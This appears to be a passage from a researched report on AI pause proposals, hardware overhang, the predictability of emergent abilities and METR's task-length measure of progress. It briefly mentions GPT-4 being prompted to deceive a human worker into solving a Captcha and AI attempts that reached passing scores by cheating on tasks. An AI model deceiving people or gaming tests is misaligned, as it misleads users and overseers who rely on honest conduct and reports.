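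Piper had seen the same models as the start of a "golden age for alignment work", because researchers could at last run useful experiments on understanding a model, changing its behaviour and noticing when it deceived. OpenAI's own documentation, which the institute cited, gave them an example of deception to study. It described how GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a Captcha, a test that websites use to keep out bots. But one prompted trick is far from the behaviour of the agents that worried Amodei in 2026, and he is probably right that alignment researchers would learn more from a month with those agents.

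But his objection covers only part of what the signatories wanted. Setting up regulators, tracking large stocks of chips, working out liability and training auditors did not require a model capable of cyberattacks. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was equally true in 2023.

Many signatories mainly wanted work on rules to start early. The institute admitted that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would direct political will towards them. An engineer who had signed, speaking anonymously to Wired, doubted that six months was enough but said that "we need that time to think about what policies we need". If rules take years to write, work on them has to begin before the models are dangerous. This is a strong argument for regulating early but a weaker one for stopping training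 early, because governments can write rules while training continues, and a pause gives them at most as many extra months as it lasts.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay from February 2026, gives a further reason not to wait. It argues that only a halt to AI hardware can address the risk, and that the halt must come soon because the economic and political burden of stopping grows exponentially. Within a few years, a halt could become politically impossible however great the danger. On that view, a pause in 2023 would have been practice for a later halt, at a time when stopping was easier.

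Piper also favoured slowing down immediately. Ideally, she wrote, developers would pause and test, make models slightly bigger, then pause and test again. But she thought the crucial pause would come later, when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and that it should last as long as alignment work needed. She thought an early pause would be valuable mainly if it helped people recognise that moment. One reader of the essay doubted that practice for the later pause was a good enough reason to pursue a bad policy.

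The AI Futures Project has since published Plan A, a dated plan for a late pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses as a test case. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when models reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, providing the verification that the 2023 letter lacked. A late pause allows years of useful progress first, but it fails if nobody recognises the critical training run before that run ends.

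### One company in the lead

The letter applied to "all AI labs", but Piper noted that most of them could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. OpenAI may have been the only company that could choose whether to pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from 30 March 2023, argued that the pause would freeze OpenAI's product while other companies, including several that employed signatories, improved theirs. Of the signatories, Musk had helped found OpenAI and then broken with it, and Emad Mostaque ran the rival developer Stability AI.

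The institute did not dispute that the request affected "a very small pool of actors". It replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. It also believed that laboratories wanted to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint commitment would relieve this pressure.

Events give the first reply some support. GPT-4 kept the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about eleven months, even though its rivals could train whatever they liked. Those rivals would probably not have overtaken OpenAI during a six-month pause. The reply would be weaker for a single company in 2026, because Amodei says the leading American developers are only a few months apart.

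A smaller lead could still do harm. Piper feared that rivals would rush to build GPT-4-sized models during the pause, and that OpenAI would then feel pressure to regain its lead with a larger training run than it had planned. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, whose Twitter threads readers summarised under her essay, similarly argued that one clear leader is safer than several developers close together, because a leader is freer to slow down when it approaches dangerous abilities. A moratorium in 2023 would have used up some of that lead before it was needed. This argument assumes that the leader would slow down later, which a company under commercial pressure might not do.

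The problem is harder between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that both gain if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is exposed. In this model, an agreement to hold back lasts only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### Hardware overhang

Barnett's best-known objection was that a pause could turn a series of manageable steps into one sudden leap when it ended. The proposed pause would have stopped only larger training runs. AI also progresses through better algorithms, which researchers would have kept improving, and chipmakers would have kept making faster chips. Once the pause ended, developers could have used all of these improvements at once. The computing power that accumulates during a pause is called a hardware overhang. Barnett thought a sudden leap more dangerous because people would have less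 chance to notice problems and adapt.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose, as an invented example, that the largest training run a developer can afford grows fourfold each year. After a six-month pause, the developer could train with twice as much computing power as when it stopped. After five years, it could use about a thousand times as much (4⁵). Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times the size of the one before, so a five-year pause would allow a leap of about one and a half generations, and a six-month pause less than a sixth of a generation. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to the pause the letter literally requested.

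But Barnett expected a ban to last longer than planned. As the overhang grew, people would become more afraid to lift the ban, so they would extend it and the overhang would grow further. He argued that governments might not get the chance to lift the limit slowly, because a war, for example, could make the United States want powerful AI quickly.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* reduces the dispute to two conditions. Limits on training lead to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades them and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. The second condition is uncertain because developers may learn things from each large training run that they need for the next, in which case extra chips will not replace the runs they missed.

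There is little historical support for the worry. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No". A later comment on the essay reports a possible exception in warship tonnage, which seems to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for those of the other great powers. Another reader questioned whether the comparison with AI works, because most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

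In some models, an overhang even lowers risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. The laboratory moves faster afterwards, so it spends less time with each dangerous model before developing the next. In this scenario, a pause at the very start adds 0.028 to accumulated hazard while the laboratory waits and removes 0.201 later. The current model becomes more dangerous to hold as time passes, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 adds more hazard than it removes.

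This favours an early pause, but depends on the assumption that a step taken twice as fast is at most twice as hazardous per month. Nobody has measured how hazard changes with speed, and if it rises more steeply than speed, the faster catch-up could add risk, as Barnett feared.

### Stopping the chips

More than two dozen researchers proposed a different approach in October 2026. Their "hardwired pause" would stop production of chips that can train frontier models, so that far less training hardware would accumulate. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years.

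The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in their commentary *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (carried in English by Mint) that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Governments could therefore control the supply of new chips at a few points.

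Chips that already exist are harder to control. Governments would have to find and register most of them, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Fithian thinks large violations would be hard to hide, because training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes ways to check that declared chips run only permitted work, but these checks cannot cover a secret data centre.

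The hardwired pause deals with the hardware half of Barnett's argument but does less about algorithms. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods would make cheating easier to hide, and that how long the pause could last depends on how fast those methods improve. A capable model running on an inference-only chip could also help researchers improve them. After the pause, chipmakers would need time to produce training chips again, which should make a leap less sudden, but the new algorithms would be ready at once.

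The proposal also needs much more political agreement than the 2023 letter did. Its designers studied only the case where the United States and China both want to pause and can verify each other's compliance. They warn that either government may lose patience and that today's frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it.

### After the letter

No laboratory announced the pause, and no government imposed one. A week after the letter, The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* observed that the industry showed "no sign of slowing down". Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. That month, seven companies, including OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would develop ways of marking AI-generated content. These promises resembled two of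 the letter's requests but did not involve stopping any training.

OpenAI released its next much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. That gap was nearly four times as long as the pause the signatories wanted. GPT-5 followed in August 2025.

Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, as saying that pretraining was waiting for reasoning methods to catch up. Companies also spent heavily on experiments to find efficient training recipes before committing to expensive runs. So a pause would probably have stopped few, if any, OpenAI training runs in the six months after the letter. Abilities still improved through better methods and reasoning models. A limit based on training size, as the institute suggested, would have missed much of this improvement.

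### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, included in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

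| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | After at least six months, with no condition |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Certain research and development at all frontier developers | When one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities | When precautions are adequate |
| Hardwired pause | Production of training-capable chips, and frontier training | When the United States and China agree | After about ten years |
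| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | At once | With scientific consensus and public support |

The new request attracted a broader coalition, including Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, five Nobel laureates. The institute's page now lists more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as for the 2023 letter. A statement that does not interfere with any product already on sale is easier to sign, so the two counts are a poor measure of how opinion changed.

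Unlike the six-month pause, the ban has a condition for ending, but it makes nobody responsible for deciding when that condition is met. The signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. In poll figures given in a reader's comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), only 5% of respondents favoured fast, unregulated development, which suggests that public support was far off.

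The point at which the Statement's restriction would begin is also less definite than in 2023, when people could at least compare a new model with the existing GPT-4. A developer could accept the Statement and still train every model it expected to fall short of superintelligence, which is close to Piper's idea of saving the decisive pause for later. To comply, the developer would have to predict what a training run would produce, and the signatories proposed no test for that.

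## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

In 2022, researchers at Google, Stanford and elsewhere described dozens of abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of these leaps came from how people scored the tests. The dispute matters for any pause that depends on predicting what a training run will produce. Developers can plan around a gradual gain, but if an ability appears suddenly, the finished model may already have it when someone first tests for it.

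### What counted as emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used graphs of test scores against the computing power used in training. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed close to guessing up to some model size and then rose well above that level. Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, where the prompt gives a few solved examples before a new question. The table lists some of the paper's cases, with model size measured in parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) that training adjusts.

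| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
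| Gaining from a chain of thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

They also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers. Scores rose smoothly with model size on 58 tasks. Abilities emerged on 67 others, 42 of them only with Google's PaLM models. On another 45, every model still scored around chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. A task's type did little to predict its group. Arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence, yet a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

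On the word-meaning test in the table, flat scores were a poor guide to how larger models would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, simply by being larger.

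The model size needed for an ability can also change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, possibly because its training data was better. A limit on training size that prevents an ability today may therefore not prevent it in a few years.

The graphs also had few points. No GPT-3 model had between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger of those two sizes used more than ten times the computing power of the smaller. The ability to add five-digit numbers could have grown steadily between those sizes and still appeared as a leap on the graph.

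### How strict scoring makes a leap

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has L tokens and the examiner accepts only a perfect one, the expected score is roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L

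For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the share of perfect answers rises almost eightfold. The model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and people would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. Only a test of several thousand questions would show that it sometimes can.

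The formula wrongly assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, but its curves look much like the published ones. To test the idea, the three researchers gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under strict scoring, the longer answers showed the familiar sudden jump in accuracy. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and larger models just made fewer mistakes. When the researchers added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under strict scoring. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at about the rate the formula predicts.

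"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most other models with reported leaps could not be queried. More than 92% of the emergent cases that Wei had labelled by hand used one of two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer or a right-or-wrong mark on a multiple-choice question. That share is weak evidence on its own, since it would be high anyway if most of the tasks used those rules. The paper provided a better test by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth and so gives partial credit for putting more probability on the right option. The leaps it examined also disappeared under this score.

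The researchers also deliberately produced an apparent jump. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that larger models perform better but that there was no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts. The article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. This goes further than the paper, which says that some reported leaps appear to be mirages and explicitly leaves open the possibility that models can have emergent abilities.

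### Whole answers have consequences

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict rule is right for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he writes, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little use. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the outcome people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. An attacker who needs ten correct steps to break into a network gains little from a model that usually gets eight of them right. If the next model usually completes all ten, the danger rises sharply even though the model improved only a little at each step.

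However, the table can make such a leap look later than it is, because an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and try again does not need a reliable model. At 0.80 per step, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 68% of the time. A model that fails most of its tests may therefore already be good enough for this attacker.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who measured the height of the jumps could predict the success. But for many real tasks, especially those that need long reasoning, nobody knows beforehand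 which smaller skills to measure, so gradual improvement may exist without helping anyone forecast the result.

Wei and colleagues had noticed the effect of scoring in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss was already improving while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly objected that the Stanford work does not explain how to predict when, or under which measures, a model will improve abruptly, "so in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

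Some jumps remain even when the scoring is less strict. Wei points to a large kink in the loss itself on a task of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities with one-step predictions or continuous measures. The argument that jumps come from the scoring method is convincing for long arithmetic answers, but it does not settle the question for language models in general.

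### Plotting abilities against loss

Loss might be a better guide than model size to when an ability will appear. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same training text, tokenization and basic design. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

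On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of maths word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Rescoring the two exam tests with the Brier score and with the probability the model gave to the correct answer didn't remove the threshold. This is good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't create every threshold. But scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so a developer who tested often during training would have seen the improvement begin.

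The 2.2 threshold does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. Even when they measured both versions' loss on the same text, the second began to beat chance at a higher loss. A developer also learns where such a threshold lies only after a model has crossed it. Du and colleagues could locate theirs because they had models with losses above and below 2.2.

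### Fine-tuning small models to see what is coming

Snell and colleagues asked whether they could predict when a later model will beat chance on a task, using only models that still perform at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than it would with prompting alone, and fine-tuning on more examples allows even weaker models to beat chance.

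They describe each score curve as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how steeply the score then rises as loss falls. In a hypothetical four-option test, B is 25%, E is 2.2, and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25%, and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%.

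The researchers fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a second curve to show how the bend moves:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fit. To predict the bend for an ordinary model, the researchers extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They based the predictions only on versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted and true bends differed by at most 0.1 units of loss.

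How far ahead the method works depends on the task. For MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it predicted correctly from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to beat chance. For tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models with about half the computing power of the first to beat chance. By comparison, OpenAI forecast much of GPT-4's coding score from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power, but only for problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

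A fourfold lead is short, given that Google's largest PaLM model took about eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. The researchers also tried to forecast progress on harder programming problems, of which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that progress would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction on.

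The method could still be useful for testing dangerous abilities, because it gives some warning before they show up under ordinary prompting, but it needs a test and training examples for each ability. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Breaking into a network requires combining skills in this way.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

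Multiple-choice tests look like the easy case because each question has only one right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps from a model's raw probabilities to its final score across five model families and twelve question sets.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it spreads its probability over every possible continuation, including many that are not among the options. Scoring ignores these and counts the answer as right if the correct option is the most probable of those listed. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 6% and the most probable wrong option 3%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option more than three times the probability that the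 small model does.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers considered only the listed options, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, though continuous, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong options. This result limits a 2023 suggestion by three of the same researchers that continuous scores would probably make forecasts more accurate.

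A good forecast therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will assign to the wrong answers. Bommarito and Katz had used a little of this information for the bar exam when they looked at how GPT-3.5 ranked its answers, not just at its first choice.

### Sudden learning inside one training run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models trained on simple tasks, such as copying a string or completing a pattern, gained abilities abruptly, at points that varied with the random numbers used to start training. Each ability appeared as the model learned a useful attention pattern, a rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers transplanted the learned pattern into an earlier version of the model, the ability appeared early, which is strong evidence that the pattern was what the model had lacked.

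Larger models learned these patterns sooner and in more of the runs, which suggests one way that size could produce apparent leaps. If a small model is unlikely to find the pattern and a large one is likely to, a graph with one model of each size may show a sharp threshold when only the probability of finding the pattern has changed. A forecast based on size could at best give the odds that a particular run will acquire the ability.

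Once training has begun, someone who knows which component to watch can better predict when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that attends to the previous token. Models need it for induction, the ability to continue a sequence they have seen before. When the component formed in each model almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, with a median lead of about 15% of the training run.

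The same signal gave false alarms in an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself. It did so in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability, and he needed a stricter rule to avoid this. His results come from one preprint on small models and apply only to abilities with known precursors, and nobody has identified a precursor for planning a cyberattack, for example.

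### What a developer can know before training

Average error is still the measure developers can predict most reliably, provided they keep the data and method similar between small and large training runs. They can often also predict gains in an ability that small models already show, as with GPT-4's coding score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite work in which an average over dozens of tests gave clearer trends than individual tests did.

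Trends on single tests are much less dependable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on attempts to predict task scores from the losses of smaller models. They found that the scores stayed close to a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Krajewski and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, finding that accuracy often follows simple curves in controlled settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites their result but notes that the trends frequently break down in realistic settings, where developers train their models in different ways. This is a serious weakness now that so much improvement comes from post-training.

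*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the dispute makes little difference to a decision made before training. Even if steady improvement underlies every jump seen under strict scoring, a developer has to know which measure to track and what value on it corresponds to success. No published method reliably identifies both for an ability that all existing models lack, and the best predictions for such abilities extend to about four times the computing power of the models tested.

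Developers therefore cannot confidently predict which new abilities a much larger training run will bring, or when in training they will appear. Abilities that nobody has thought to test are the hardest to predict. Wei notes that researchers have not tried every possible task, so they do not know all the abilities that have already emerged in existing models.

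## Measuring progress by the length of tasks, 2019 to 2026

A measure that covers many generations of models can show how quickly ability is growing overall, even if nobody can say which abilities a training run will bring. Most benchmarks can't do this, because a test that is hard for one generation is often trivial two generations later. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a scale that lasts longer and applied it to models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, called the model's time horizon.

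### From human working times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests.

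The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. One of the longer ones is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. METR adjusts this setup using a small, separate set of tasks. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task in the main set. Reviewers look for attempts that got a passing score by cheating and rescore them. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

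Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 1 has a 67% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 33% for a two-hour task. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of its tasks and attempts.

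The horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, not by how long a model can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

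### From minutes to a working day

The values in the table below up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the revised set of horizons that METR (2026) published in January. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, and the table takes it from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

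| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
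| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. Growth may have been faster, since the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the models and tasks they cover. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

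| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting the trend later makes it steeper, which suggests that progress has sped up, but the revision of the tasks also made it steeper. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or repaired tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new set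 better overall, so 131 days is the better estimate of the rate since 2023. The 89-day figure relies on the fewest models and a short period.

METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but news reports in November 2026 said it showed one every four months. Four months is close to the 131-day figure that METR published ten months after the original chart.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the doubling time less than the choice of tasks does. METR treats each task's human time as exact and leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences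 between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubled every human time would also double every horizon, leaving the doubling time unchanged.

The chart would understate the pace of progress if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, which would make the horizons of recent models too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

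Doublings also vary in difficulty. Using data on 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks generally get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, but that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was near the start of the easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the end of it, so the 17-fold increase between them was probably less impressive than it sounds. Growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale.

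### One release against the trend

The doubling time implied by two successive models is the time between their releases divided by the number of doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and had a horizon of 320 minutes, compared with GPT-5's 214, an increase of 0.58 doublings. At that rate, doubling would take 188 days, much slower than the recent trend. Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later with a horizon 2.25 times as long, which implies a doubling time of only 62 days. Someone watching individual releases would have seen progress slow in November and then triple in speed by February.

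These numbers depend too much on the choice of tasks to support either conclusion. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. That gives a doubling time of 102 days, so the apparent slowdown disappears.

The second comparison has a different problem, because the table gives Opus 4.5's horizon from before a correction and Opus 4.6's from after it. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that keeps the curve from following noise too closely. If the correction also lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 10%, for example, the implied doubling time would be 55 days.

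Running the same tests again can also change a result. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran several models on the original tasks in both the old and new systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes in one and 164 in the other, a difference equal to almost two months of progress at the 131-day rate. METR attributes most of these differences to chance, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

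Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 196-day trend predicts 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6, the 131-day trend 7.9 hours, and the 89-day trend 9.4 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours is above all three predictions, but its interval is wide enough, at 5.3 to 66 hours, to include them all. So Opus 4.6 may have been a jump, or it may have fit even the slowest of these trends.

The intervals for neighbouring models overlap heavily. The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are each within the other model's interval, and Mythos Preview's whole interval is inside Opus 4.6's. Models further apart are easier to distinguish. GPT-5's interval ends at 8 hours, just below the 8.5 hours where Mythos Preview's begins, and GPT-4's interval is far below every other model's in the table.

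Two models are easier to compare than their overlapping confidence intervals suggest. Much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, and the models attempt mostly the same ones. If the set contains unusually easy long tasks, both horizons will be too high, but their ratio may still be about right. A task-by-task comparison could therefore show that one model is better even when the intervals overlap. It would be less useful for judging whether the gain was larger than the trend, because that requires a precise estimate of the size of the gain.

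A single release can still change a careful forecaster's mind, as it did Cotra's. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but it was only one doubling short of her 24-hour forecast, with ten months left in the year.

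### Running out of long tasks

The intervals for the strongest models are wide because few of METR's tasks are hard enough for them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, so one more success raises the success rate on tasks of that length by 20 percentage points. Repeated attempts help little when there are so few different tasks.

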